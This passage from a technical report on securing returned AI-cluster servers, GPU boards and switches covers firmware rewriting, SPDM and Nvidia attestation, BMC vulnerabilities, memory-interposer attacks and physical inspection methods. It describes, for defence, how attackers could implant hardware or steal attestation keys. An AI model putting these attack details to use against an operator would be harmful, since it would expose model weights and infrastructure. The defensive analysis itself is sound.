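To have a 50% chance of getting an altered part into the chosen server, the attacker must alter half the pool and accept a 95% risk of detection. The true risk is lower because real inspections will miss some alterations. Random assignment and sampling together still work much better than either alone, because random assignment forces the attacker to alter many parts, which makes sampling more likely to find one.

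Software that neither the storekeeper nor the technician controls must pick the part at random, after the work order names the server. The log should record which parts were available and which one the software picked. If a technician rejects the chosen part as faulty, the software should pick another, and somebody should test the rejected one. A person could get around the random choice by repeatedly rejecting parts.

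Random assignment is mainly useful against an attacker who knows about a failure in advance, has caused it, or can see the support case. If the attacker can't predict which server will fail, one altered GPU in a cluster of 12,500 similar servers has only about a 1 in 12,500 chance of going to a chosen server, whichever part the store issues first.

Random assignment doesn't help if any server would serve the attacker's purpose. The altered GPU will leave the store sooner or later, and if every server holds model weights or can reach the machines that do, the attacker succeeds wherever it is installed. Random assignment also fails if someone altered the whole batch before delivery, or if the pool holds only one spare of a rare switch. For such switches, the operator has to rely on the entry check, and it may be worth buying a second one from a different supplier to compare it with.

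## Rewriting and measuring the firmware of a returned unit

Once staff know which unit has arrived, they replace its firmware with a copy they trust, then have each component report signed fingerprints, or measurements, of what it now runs. Both steps are necessary because an update can appear to succeed when it has failed, and measurements don't cover every setting and component.

### The order of work in quarantine

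1. Connect the unit only to an isolated test network, and give it no passwords, keys or data from production.
2. Read out the existing firmware and settings, and keep the copies as evidence.
3. Write known-good firmware to every component that accepts it, including the backup copies.
4. Reset the settings and keys.
5. Unplug the unit completely, then start it again.
6. Measure the firmware, compare the results with reference measurements, and store them in the baseline record.

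Staff should isolate a returned unit before plugging it in, because its BMC starts running as soon as it has power, and malicious BMC firmware can attack any network it reaches. Isolation also stops a component from forwarding a challenge to a genuine component elsewhere and returning that component's answer. The test network needs its own switch and control computer. Staff should wipe that computer regularly, since a compromised unit could infect it and it could then infect the next unit tested.

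Staff have to read out the old firmware before rewriting it, because rewriting destroys the evidence. They can request a copy through the BMC or use an external programmer, a small device that connects directly to the memory chip holding the firmware. The programmer gives better evidence because the suspect firmware isn't running during the read. The copy will rarely be identical to the vendor's file, since the same chip often holds settings, logs and serial numbers, so staff should compare the program code separately. If the code differs from every version the vendor has released, they should keep the unit unchanged for an investigation. The copies need little storage, about 4.4 terabytes a year at 12 units a day and one gigabyte each.

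The new firmware should come directly from the vendor, through a computer that has never touched the returned unit. Staff should check its signature and try it first on a machine that never left the site. Installing the version that the rest of the cluster runs is simplest, but it isn't always possible. For systems that use NVIDIA's confidential-computing features, the company's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out downgrading HGX Hopper firmware from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. If a depot has installed 1.8.0 and the cluster runs an earlier version, the operator has to approve 1.8.0 and get reference measurements for it.

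The reset comes after the rewrite so that the suspect firmware doesn't carry it out. It should cover BMC accounts and certificates, the list of trusted boot signers, and the contents of the TPM. Some components also store a public key for checking updates. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) warns that an attacker who installs a key before the rightful owner does can later authorize malicious updates. Staff should check whose key is installed, especially on a refurbished part. If an earlier owner replaced the manufacturer's certificates, the part may have to go back to the manufacturer to have them restored.

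Rewriting a whole chip can also erase serial numbers, network addresses and licenses. Staff should restore these from the baseline record, not from the copy they just took.

Unplugging the unit matters because standby power keeps the BMC running when the server restarts. The Open Compute Project says devices should restart from their hardware root of trust after a complete loss of power.

### Three ways to write the new firmware

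| Method | What the result depends on | Staff time per unit | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update through the BMC | The firmware already on the BMC | About 10 minutes of attention | No effect |
| External programmer | The programmer and the new image | One to two hours | May end it |
| Update enforced by a separate root of trust | The root-of-trust chip and its connection to the memory chip | About 10 minutes of attention | No effect |

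The times are rough estimates. In an ordinary update, the BMC receives the file, checks its signature, writes it to memory and reports that it has finished. Malicious firmware on the BMC could discard the file and still display the new version number. If a suspect BMC reports a successful update, that therefore shows little more than that the BMC responds to commands.

An external programmer avoids this problem because the BMC is off while the programmer writes the chip. Staff can then read the chip back and compare its contents with the image. But someone has to open the machine, find the right chip and attach a clip to it, and some chips must come off the board. At 12 units a day and an hour and a half each, this would take 18 hours of skilled work a day. The operator also needs the vendor's written permission, since NVIDIA's DGX terms void support for customers who tamper with the case.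 A vendor could blame a later fault on the clip.

Even a flash programmer can't reach every memory region in a returned unit. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL switch tray, five components each have an external root of trust, a separate chip that guards the component's firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, each component has two flash memories, and each root of trust has two more regions inside the chip. Staff would have to write ten flash memories, and the programmer still couldn't reach the ten internal regions.

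A separate root of trust gives most of the benefit with far less work. Google's Titan chip sits between the firmware's memory chip and the components that load the firmware, the BMC and the processor. Google (2024) says that its latest designs can rebuild an entire machine from one working Titan chip. It also acknowledges that attackers can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the relatively slow connection to the memory chip. Someone with a soldering iron could reach that connection in an afternoon in a workshop. Google says that a root of trust built into the processor is harder to attack.

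For hardware with a separate root of trust, it is sensible to update the firmware through the BMC and then take measurements signed by the root of trust. If the BMC reported the update as installed without installing it, the measurements will not match the new firmware. Boards without a separate root of trust need the programmer, at least before they go into the most sensitive machines. For less sensitive machines, the operator could use the programmer on a random tenth of units. This would take less than two hours a day, but a single altered unit would have only a 10% chance of being selected. If the BMC is on a separate module, as on some HPE servers, replacing the module with one from the operator's own accepted stock may be quicker than rewriting it.

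### Update checks that failed

The signature check on an update can be faulty. In January 2025, Supermicro patched three flaws in its BMC's firmware check, one of which, CVE-2024-10237, could let an attacker install malicious firmware. Ivanov (2025), writing for the security firm Binarly, reported that its researchers had found CVE-2025-7937, a way around the patch for that flaw, and CVE-2025-6198, a similar flaw in other products. In both cases, a specially prepared file made the check misidentify which part of the file was signed (The Hacker News, 2025).

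CVE-2025-6198 also bypassed the BMC's root of trust, so a root of trust helps only if the vendor has built it correctly. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the fix for that flaw was also incomplete and led to another vulnerability.

CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 are rated medium severity (6.6 and 6.4), probably because an attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC or has to trick an administrator. These scores understate the danger for a returned unit, since a repair technician often has those rights. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-7937 in September 2025. It lists one board for each flaw, the X12STW and the X13SEM-F, so owners of Supermicro GPU servers need to check the vendor's advisories for their own models.

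Attackers have exploited a different BMC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, which lets them bypass the login remotely. It affects MegaRAC, BMC software from AMI that many server makers use. AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, 2025. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the firm that disclosed the flaw.

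AMI issued patches in March 2025, and by then more than 1,000 servers running MegaRAC software were exposed online, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*. A spare server shelved before the patches came out can still let an intruder in, even if its firmware is genuine and matches its reference measurements. Staff should update it before it joins any shared management network.

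Staff have to rewrite the earliest boot code as well as the main software, as attacks on Cisco firewalls showed in 2025. Cisco reported that September that attackers had broken into some ASA 5500-X firewalls and changed ROMMON, the program that starts the device. The change survived reboots and software upgrades because neither replaced ROMMON. Cisco found it only on models without its Secure Boot and Trust Anchor protections, which check the boot code in hardware. It then released software that detects and removes the change.

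The attackers got into these firewalls over the network while the devices were in service. A technician with the device on a bench would have had an easier job. An operator who gets an older switch or firewall back from repair should ask the vendor how to verify the first program it runs at boot, and consider retiring models that have no hardware check for that program.

### How a component proves what it runs

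The Open Compute Project's requirements specify how a server should use SPDM to check its components' identities and firmware.

1. The verifier finds out which components are present and which of them support attestation.
2. Each component sends its certificate chain. The verifier checks every signature up to the manufacturer's root certificate and makes sure that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
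3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the component signs it with its private key.
4. The component sends its measurements, with a signature that also covers a fresh nonce.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference measurements.
6. The verifier's policy determines what happens next: it can admit the component, limit what it can do, repair it, isolate it or disable it.

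During this exchange, the server can hold its PCI Express connections in reset so that a suspect network card can't read the server's memory until the card has passed. The Open Compute Project recommends that components be able to describe their capabilities within 15 seconds of getting power, even while their PCI Express connections are off. It also makes the challenge in step 3 mandatory, although the SPDM standard leaves it optional.

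The measurements are useful only if malicious firmware can't alter them. Because each stage fingerprints the next before running it, an earlier stage has already recorded malicious code by the time that code runs. A component can combine several fingerprints in one register with a hash function, which turns any input into a short, practically unique value:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ next fingerprint)

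The symbol ‖ means joining two values end to end. If a component loads program A and then program B, the register ends with Hash(Hash(0 ‖ A) ‖ B). Changing either program, or their order, changes the result. Code that runs later can add to the register but can't compute an addition that would restore the expected value.

The Open Compute Project requires measurements to include everything that affects a device's security, such as code, security settings and enabled test connections. Measurements should leave out details that change often and don't affect security, since these would cause constant false alarms. The Project mentions that a device could also measure its flash chip's serial number, which would reveal whether someone had replaced the chip. Manufacturers must supply a statement showing how a device meets the requirements, so a buyer can ask for it and check whether the device measures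 the serial number.

The requirements allow the BMC to act as the verifier, which is reasonable in normal operation but not for a returned server, whose BMC may have been tampered with. The verifier should be a separate computer, with the BMC only passing messages along. That computer must also choose the nonce. On NVIDIA's GB200 NVL switches, the command-line tool lets the user omit the nonce, in which case the BMC generates one. A malicious BMC could then reuse a saved nonce and the genuine answer that went with it. HPE also describes the nonce as optional when fetching measurements from a storage controller, whereas NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* requires the client to generate a new one for each request.

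At Google, Titan automatically releases a machine's credentials only if the machine has started with approved firmware and software, so a machine with the wrong firmware can't identify itself to the rest of the fleet (Google, 2024). Google also generates a new component list after each part swap. An operator without a system like Titan can get a similar effect by issuing new credentials to a returned machine only after staff have checked its measurements.

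### Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia's verification software is designed for GPUs in confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data moving to and from the GPU. A cluster that doesn't normally use this mode can enable it on a test server in quarantine. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) tested H100 GPUs on Google's cloud and found that a driver newer than the one in Nvidia's guide crashed the system. The test server should therefore use exactly the software versions Nvidia lists.

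The GPU signs a report on its built-in firmware (VBIOS), its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. Fuses are tiny switches in a chip that can be set but never reset. A verifier compares the report with Nvidia's reference files, which are available from a public service described in the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*. The verifier can run locally or on Nvidia's servers. In a quarantine area, the separate verification computer should contact Nvidia's services, so the returned unit never needs an internet connection.

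Staff shouldn't stop at the overall pass or fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the individual results, which include:

- whether each certificate is valid, expired or revoked;
- whether the report contains the right nonce and a valid signature;
- whether the measurements match, with one version of the software also listing which ones don't;
- whether the GPU's debugging features are on;
- the GPU's identity and firmware versions, which staff can compare with the baseline.

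The "driver" measurements don't cover the whole driver. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that verification still passed with a modified kernel driver loaded. Someone replied that attestation covers the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU but not the driver itself. CENSUS reached the same conclusion and recommended checking the driver through the processor's own attestation.

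This gap is serious for a customer who rents GPUs from a cloud provider, but much less so for someone testing a returned GPU, because the driver comes from the test server's disk, which the operator controls. If a complete server comes back with its drives, staff should reinstall the operating system and driver.

CENSUS also found that customers couldn't independently verify some of the firmware they had to trust. Nvidia makes the chip, signs its certificate and publishes the reference measurements. A match therefore shows that the GPU runs the firmware Nvidia says it should, which protects well against a dishonest technician but not against an attacker inside Nvidia's signing system.

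### Nvidia switches and network cards

On the GB200 NVL switch tray, separate root-of-trust chips measure the BMC, the programmable logic, the small CPU's startup firmware and the two NVLink switch chips. A TPM measures the bootloaders of the switch's operating system and part of the startup settings. Staff need to collect the root-of-trust chips' measurements through the BMC, and the TPM's measurements through the operating system and its own network ports.

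Each root-of-trust chip returns 64 measurements, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*. Of these, 28 have reference values, 24 are reserved or unused, and 12 are details such as serial numbers and build dates. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. This is right for an automatic check, but staff handling a returned unit should also compare the 12 details with the baseline. A changed root-of-trust serial number means someone has replaced the chip or the board it sits on.

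The 28 values cover the active firmware and the backup copy, where an attacker could otherwise hide modified firmware. They also cover the keys that the chip trusts and a record of debug tokens, which are signed files that unlock special functions for engineers. The record shows whether a token is installed now, whether one was installed before, and how many times. If a depot used a token to diagnose the switch, the record won't match the reference, and the depot should be able to explain why.

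Nvidia's network cards keep less history. According to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the ConnectX-8 reports whether a debug token is in use or has been applied since the last reset. A technician could therefore use a token and then clear the evidence by restarting the card. The ConnectX-8 also reports fingerprints of its firmware settings and hardware configuration. For the older ConnectX-7, the reference values in Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* cover four levels of boot firmware but no settings. A ConnectX-7 with genuine firmware but altered settings could pass, so staff have to compare its settings with the baseline separately.

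Operators can't add their own attestation certificates to the root-of-trust chips on Nvidia's switches, because Nvidia supports only its own certificates. They have to keep a list of accepted identities outside the hardware instead. The Open Compute Project's design does let the owner of a device certify it.

### Other switches

For switches from other manufacturers, the best general guide is RFC 9683, *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, Internet Engineering Task Force, 2024). It describes how a management computer can check routers, switches and firewalls that contain a TPM or an equivalent chip.

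The procedure in RFC 9683 resembles SPDM. As the switch starts, each stage records a fingerprint of the next in the TPM and adds an entry to an event log. The management computer sends a nonce, and the TPM signs it together with the recorded values. The computer checks the signature, recalculates the values from the log, and compares the entries with reference values signed by the manufacturer. Staff need the log to identify which program changed, because the TPM's combined values show only that something did. The RFC also lets owners replace the manufacturer's keys with their own, which helps them recognize their own switches.

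How useful a switch's TPM measurements are depends on the manufacturer. The manufacturer may not publish reference values, or the measurements may stop at the operating system's kernel and leave out the programs that control traffic. The measurements cover code that runs on the switch's CPU, so the main forwarding chip, the BMC and the power supplies may remain unmeasured. Before buying, an operator should ask the manufacturer to demonstrate a check on a switch with deliberately altered software.

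### What the measurements cover

The table applies to a GPU compute tray and a switch. A DPU is a network card with its own processors and operating system. A retimer is a small chip that cleans up a high-speed signal and retransmits it so it can travel farther.

| Component | Found in | Can staff rewrite it? | What measures it | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU firmware | Both | Yes | TPM or separate root of trust | Some settings |
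| BMC | Both | Yes | Separate root of trust, if there is one | Changes in memory after startup |
| GPU | Tray | Yes, with firmware signed by Nvidia | The GPU's own root of trust | The kernel driver; added wiring |
| NVLink switch chip | Switch | Yes | Separate root of trust | Added wiring |
| Network card or DPU | Tray | Yes | The card itself, on recent Nvidia models | Settings, on the ConnectX-7 |
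| Programmable logic | Both | Usually, with the BMC | Separate root of trust on Nvidia's switch; often nothing elsewhere | Small logic chips with no root of trust |
| Retimers | Mainly tray | Sometimes | Often nothing | Their firmware |
| Power supplies | Both | Sometimes, with a vendor's tool | Usually nothing | Their controllers' firmware |
| Drives | Both | Yes | The drive itself, on some models | Hidden storage areas |
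| Optics and cables | Both | Some optics and active cables | Usually nothing | Their firmware and any added electronics |

The entries for retimers, power supplies, optics and cables describe common practice, which will vary by model. None of these components is on Nvidia's list of attesting parts in the switch tray.

Some unseen parts are more dangerous than others. A power supply has a slow connection to the BMC and could shut down the machine, but it can't read model weights. A retimer or an active cable carries the data itself. Extracting anything useful from that stream would require fitting a capable chip into very little space, so the threat comes mainly from states.

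Operators can avoid part of the problem by keeping removable parts on site. If the vendor accepts a unit without its power supplies, drives, optics and cables, staff can remove them in minutes before it leaves and put the same ones back when it returns. Retimers and soldered logic chips have to travel with the board, so the operator's only options are to inspect them physically, ask the vendor for a way to read their firmware, or replace the board.

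### How a clean result can be wrong

A matching fingerprint shows that a component loaded approved firmware when it started. An attacker can still use a known flaw in approved firmware, as with the unpatched MegaRAC software, so the operator needs its own list of minimum versions as well as the vendor's reference measurements. An attacker can also change a program in memory after startup. Cutting power to a returned unit before restarting it removes such a change, unless the change can reinstall itself from a component that nobody measured.

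Another weakness, the Open Compute Project warns, is that firmware on an external flash chip can change after it is measured and before it runs. A circuit on the connection to the chip could supply clean firmware for the check and altered firmware afterwards. The remedy is to check every read, but this has to be built into the hardware, so an operator can only ask the vendor whether its components do it.

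An attacker who steals a component's private key can sign any report. In 2025, three teams with physical access to servers demonstrated this kind of risk by placing interposers on the memory.

| Attack | Memory | Reported cost | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to protected memory on Intel processors, and a way around AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Theft of an Intel processor's attestation key |
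| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Theft of keys on newer Intel and AMD processors |

Three papers from 2025 used interposers between the processor and its memory to attack processors' protections for confidential computing, which encrypt data in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The interposer in *Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, behaves normally during startup and later redirects memory requests. Those in *WireTap*, by Seto and colleagues, and *TEE.fail*, by Chuang and colleagues, only record traffic. *TEE.fail* also showed that forged processor attestation could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the processor's protection.

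Intel and AMD replied that these protections aren't meant to prevent attacks with physical access. The weakness lies largely in how the hardware encrypts memory, so ordinary updates can't simply remove it from processors already in use. Google is developing a related defense, a standard way to defeat interposers between a processor and its root of trust, and the Trusted Computing Group has published guidance on TPM interposers.

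These results are strong evidence that a well-equipped workshop could do the same to a server during a depot repair. The workshop could use an interposer to steal the attestation key, then remove the interposer and return the machine with nothing added to it. This differs from the usual concern, which is an interposer left in the machine, where an inspector may find it by eye or with X-rays. The thief could then make another computer pass as the protected server and wait for someone to send it secrets.

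A stolen attestation key is a danger only if the operator releases secrets based on the processor's attestation. Such an operator should link the attestation to the machine's network location and to the operator's own list of identities, so that the key alone isn't enough to obtain the secrets. For the most sensitive machines, the operator can also replace the processor with one from its own stock after a depot repair. An operator who doesn't use confidential computing loses nothing from the theft, but an interposer left on the memory could still read or change its data.

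### Innocent and suspicious mismatches

Most mismatches after a repair will have an ordinary cause. If one unit in 20 has a mismatch, a cluster with 12 returned units a day will see about four mismatches a week. Staff will soon stop taking mismatches seriously if they treat each one as an attack, but accepting any plausible explanation will eventually let a real attack through. A better rule is to accept an explanation only if it predicts something staff can check.

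| What staff find | Possible innocent cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Newer firmware than before | The depot or factory updated it | The fingerprint matches the vendor's reference for exactly that version |
| Different hardware configuration | The replacement board is a newer revision | The vendor confirms the revision for that serial number, and other boards of that revision give the same value |
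| No reference value | The vendor hasn't published one for this version | Install a version that has one and measure again |
| A GPU's measurements changed after memory diagnostics | The diagnostics switched off a faulty memory channel | Update the driver and measure again |
| The active and backup copies differ | The switch is still copying the new firmware | Wait several minutes and measure again |
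| The BMC matches, but the programmable logic doesn't | Someone updated only one of them | Install both from the same package |
| An expired certificate | The part spent too long in storage | Check the dates and ask the vendor for a replacement |

The memory case is common enough that NVIDIA issued an advisory about it. On certain Hopper GPUs, diagnostics run when an operator is considering an RMA can permanently disable a faulty memory channel so that the GPU can stay in service. This changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers before version 550.127.05 report a mismatch. If the mismatch remains after the driver is updated to that version or later, something other than the memory repair is causing it.

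A missing reference value needs more care than a wrong one, because some software will skip it without warning. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises customers not to use driver or VBIOS versions for which the reference lookup fails. If no suitable version exists, staff can compare the unit with several others that have the same version and never left the site. A match with those units is fair evidence, and stronger than a match with units from the same delivery, since someone could have altered the whole batch.

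A legitimate firmware update can also change a component's identity key, because the Open Compute Project allows designs in which the key depends partly on the first changeable firmware. The vendor should be able to say whether a model works this way. Staff can test this by installing the same update on an identical part from their own stock.

Other results are suspicious from the start:

- a signature that fails, or a report with the wrong nonce;
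- a signing key that the vendor doesn't recognize;
- firmware older than the version the unit left with, especially if the older version has known flaws;
- debugging features that are on, or a debug token that the depot didn't mention;
- a fingerprint that matches no version the vendor has released.

Even these can have harmless causes, such as a bug in the verification software. Staff should save the report, repeat the check from a second verification computer, and run it on a known-good unit of the same model. If the known-good unit also fails, the fault is probably in the test setup. If only the returned unit fails, staff should leave it unplugged and send the saved firmware to the vendor's security team rather than the repair depot, which would be judging its own work.

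If a GPU's measurements don't match, Nvidia's troubleshooting guide tells customers to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the device if the problem remains. For a returned unit, staff should save the first report before the reset and keep the failure on record even if the second attempt succeeds. A GPU that fails once in ten starts may have a loose connection or may be loading different firmware on some starts. Ten more complete restarts take an hour or two and will usually show whether the failure happens again.

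## Physical inspection of returned servers, GPU boards and switches

Only physical inspection can find an added chip, soldered wire or interposer that reports nothing about itself. Researchers placed such interposers on server memory in 2025. Inspection also covers parts with no identity key or readable firmware, such as connectors, voltage regulators and most cables.

Physical inspection can't establish what happens inside a chip. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an instrument for checking nuclear warheads. The instrument's signal path consists of about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and single transistors, and an inspector can X-ray, test or take apart each one. The paper contrasts these parts with an integrated circuit, which would be difficult to verify fully with current technology. A GPU board consists largely of integrated circuits,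 so inspection can show little more than that the right-looking parts are in the right places with nothing extra between them.

### Why repair makes differences hard to judge

A repaired board rarely looks the way it did when it left. Fresh solder is shinier than old solder, a removed heat sink comes back with new thermal paste, and the technician has to break the seals to reach the board. The replacement part may come from a different supplier or be a later revision. Most differences from the baseline record will therefore be legitimate results of the repair.

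Some differences appear even without a repair. For *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) bought seven new motherboards of the same model and found two legitimate versions, from different production lines, with different transistors in one position.

The location of a difference is often more informative than its type. New solder around a replaced part is normal, but new solder ten centimeters away needs an explanation. The operator should ask the depot for a repair report that lists every part installed or removed, every place the technician soldered, and every heat sink taken off, with photographs before and after. A dishonest technician could invent a repair to explain the traces of an implant, so staff should also compare the area with the same area on an accepted unit of the same model.

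| Method | Time per unit | Equipment | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and packaging | 5–10 minutes | Earlier photographs, a magnifier | Anything done in the workshop |
| Weighing | 5 minutes | A precise scale | Small additions to heavy units |
| Photographs | 10–30 minutes once the board is visible | A fixed camera and lights | Anything under a chip or heat sink |
| Opening and partial disassembly | One hour to half a day | Trained staff, the vendor's tools | The inside of chips and boards |
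| X-ray and CT | Half an hour to several days | An X-ray cabinet or a laboratory | Firmware; what a chip does |
| Impedance test | About an hour after preparation | A network analyzer and probes | Parts that avoid the power circuits |
| Power recording | Minutes after preparation | A current sensor and a recorder | Functions that don't run during the test |
| Radio monitoring | Continuous | Antennas inside the case | Areas the radio waves don't reach |

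Most of these times are rough estimates. None of the published tests below used an AI server, so their detection rates show what a method can do in principle but not how well it would work on a GPU tray.

### Seals and packaging

Opening a sealed box or case leaves a visible mark on the seal. Staff check the seal's number against a list the depot sent separately, then compare the seal with a photograph taken when it was applied. They look for stretched edges, leftover glue and signs of heat from a hair dryer. A dab of glitter nail polish over a screw is harder to copy than a printed number because the flakes settle in a random pattern, which staff can photograph.

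A seal on the carton can reveal tampering only during shipping, but seals inside the unit can also show whether certain parts were disturbed during the repair. If the vendor permits it, staff can seal the heat sinks and plug-in cards before the unit leaves. A depot that replaces a power board has no reason to disturb the seal on a network card, so if that seal is broken, staff can ask the depot why.

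### The card readers of 2008

The best-known case of finding implants by weight involves card readers used in shops. In October 2008 The Daily Telegraph reported that criminals had added hardware to hundreds of these readers in Britain and other European countries. The added parts copied card details and PINs and sent them over mobile phone networks to Lahore, Pakistan. Cluley's *Chip-and-pin fraud hits European supermarkets* lists Britain, Ireland, Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands as the countries that received altered readers.

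After MasterCard discovered the fraud, it alerted stores, which examined tens of thousands of machines. According to the Telegraph, the altered machines were three to four ounces (85 to 113 grams) heavier, and weighing was the simplest way to find them. Finextra's *Fraudsters rigging Chip and PIN terminals to steal data* also reports that retailers weighed thousands of readers, but its source is the Telegraph.

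Much of the story depends on one newspaper interview with Joel Brenner, then the US National Counterintelligence Executive. The payments consultancy Consult Hyperion (2008) called it the strangest chip-and-PIN story of recent days. John Gilmore asked in a mailing-list post, *Chip-and-pin card reader supply-chain subversion 'has netted millions from British shoppers'* (2008), why a US official was announcing it and not the banks or stores. A later account in The Independent also cites a MasterCard investigator who put the losses at tens of millions of pounds, which makes the fraud fairly credible. The evidence for the weight difference is weaker because the 100-gram figure seems to come only from the Telegraph, though it is plausible for a circuit with its own mobile phone connection.

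### Weighing a GPU tray

A card reader weighs perhaps half a kilogram, so the reported additions would have made it about a fifth heavier. If a GPU compute tray weighs 30 kilograms, a three-gram implant adds only 0.01%. Some scales can show single grams at this weight, so the difficulty is how much a clean tray's weight varies between weighings.

Drives are the largest source of variation in weight. NVL72 trays have eight drive slots, some of which may be empty, according to *Part II*, a report on hardware for verifying how companies use AI chips (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). One drive can weigh 100 grams. Staff can remove the drives before weighing, but 20 milliliters of leftover coolant would still add about 20 grams, and new thermal paste or a different screw can add a gram or more.

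Suppose these effects give clean trays a standard deviation of 20 grams around their baseline weight, and staff investigate every tray more than 40 grams above baseline. They would investigate about 2.3% of clean trays and 3.2% of trays with the three-gram implant, so weighing would miss almost all of these implants.

The same implant would be easy to find on a network card. If clean cards average 200 grams with a standard deviation of half a gram, staff can set the limit at one gram above normal. They would investigate about 2.3% of clean cards, but they would catch practically every card with three extra grams. Weighing therefore suits network cards, power supplies, optics and cables, which staff can remove and compare with several accepted copies. Weighing a whole tray mainly reveals large mistakes, such as a missing heat sink or a forgotten drive.

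Weighing misses very small implants even on a card, because a chip a few millimeters across weighs well under a tenth of a gram. An attacker can also hide an implant's added weight. A reader comment under Schneier's *New Chip-and-Pin Scam in the UK* (2008) joked that the criminals should have added four ounces of dead weight to the readers they left alone. An attacker in a workshop could more easily file a little metal off a bracket.

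### Photographs

Staff photograph both sides of a board at acceptance, using a fixed camera and lights. When the board returns, they take the same pictures, align them with the old ones and switch back and forth between the two sets on a screen, which makes an added part seem to blink. Marking the area of the declared repair before comparing keeps the many harmless changes there from distracting the inspector.

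Factories similarly use automated optical inspection, which checks for assembly mistakes with cameras and software. *FPIC* (2022) treats this technique as central to affordable checks on assembled boards. Mehta (2020), a review prompted by the Bloomberg report on Supermicro, also stresses the need for better visual inspection. *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (Weiss, 2025) proposes training image-recognition software on factory inspection pictures to find altered components.

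Good results in detecting factory defects don't carry over to detecting implants. *BoardVision* detects assembly defects on complete motherboards. A defect such as a crooked connector looks wrong on any board, but a careful attacker will choose an implant that looks like an ordinary component. To find such an implant, staff need to compare the board with its own baseline photograph rather than rely on a general model of what boards look like.

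Photographs also don't show what is under a chip, heat sink or metal shield, or inside the board. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone can remove or cover the markings on a chip. A modified chip with the right markings will look genuine in photographs.

### Opening the tray

Opening the unit lets staff photograph hidden surfaces and examine the connectors, where an interposer would be. An interposer has some thickness, so the module above it sits slightly higher or needs different spacers. Staff can measure the gap and compare it with the gap in an accepted unit. Removing the module makes it easier to tell whether an interposer is present, because staff can see both halves of the connector.

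Inspection takes longer on AI hardware than on an ordinary server. To examine the connectors under all eight GPUs, staff have to remove each heavy module with its heat sink and refit it with the right force, which could take half a day. On a liquid-cooled tray, they may also have to disconnect the cold plates, the metal blocks that carry coolant over the chips. It makes sense to start with the connectors the technician had to open, along with the network cards and cables, which are easy to remove and carry valuable data.

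### X-ray and CT

An X-ray image shows metal through plastic and circuit board, so it can reveal a chip hidden under another component or a wire inside the board. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) describes research that used X-ray images to identify security problems on circuit boards and proposed analyzing the images automatically. But in a flat image, parts on both sides of the board overlap with the copper layers between them. Computed tomography (CT) avoids this by taking many images from different angles and using them to calculate an image of each layer.

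The main drawback of detailed physical analysis is the time it takes. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) estimates that X-ray, CT or destructive analysis takes hours to days per part. If 12 units were returned each day and each needed a day of scanning, the operator would need 12 machines running constantly. A quick flat X-ray image of one suspicious corner is much more practical, especially if staff have an X-ray cabinet on site.

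Thummala and colleagues also warn that interpreting an X-ray becomes subjective without a trusted reference image. An X-ray of a modern server board shows thousands of solder joints, too many for anyone to remember which ones belong there. If the operator didn't X-ray the unit at acceptance, the next best reference is another accepted board of the same revision. Large heat sinks block the view, so staff usually have to remove them before taking the X-ray.

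### Impedance tests

Inspectors can check for added chips by measuring the impedance of a board's power network. Impedance is how strongly a circuit resists alternating current, and it varies with frequency. Almost every chip on a board draws power from the same network of copper and voltage regulators, so an added chip slightly changes that network's impedance. With the board off, a network analyzer sends in weak signals at many frequencies, and software compares the resulting curve with curves from known-good boards.

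Zhu and colleagues tested this on several kinds of board, using a commercial network analyzer and a probe they built for about $20.

| What differed | Boards tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three malicious circuits added to an Arduino Due | 5 clean, 5 altered | All identified correctly |
| A recycled main chip on a PYNQ-Z1 | 3 original, 2 replaced | All identified correctly |
| A recycled main chip on a PYNQ-Z2 | 3 original, 2 replaced | Errors, because original chips from different weeks also differed |
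| One transistor on a computer motherboard | 4 of one version, 3 of the other | All identified correctly |
| A counterfeit network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | All identified correctly, even through the motherboard's slot |

With only five altered boards, all detected, the true detection rate could still be as low as about one half. Accuracy also depended on the choice of measuring points. On the Arduino Due, it was between 62% and 91% with one point and 100% with four.

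In the test most useful for repair, the researchers removed the main chip from all five PYNQ-Z1 boards and soldered the same chip back on. This resoldering alone produced difference scores of 2.7 to 11.4, far below the alarm level of 100. A legitimate replacement might still set off an alarm, since the method flagged a harmless transistor change on the motherboards and doesn't show why two boards differ.

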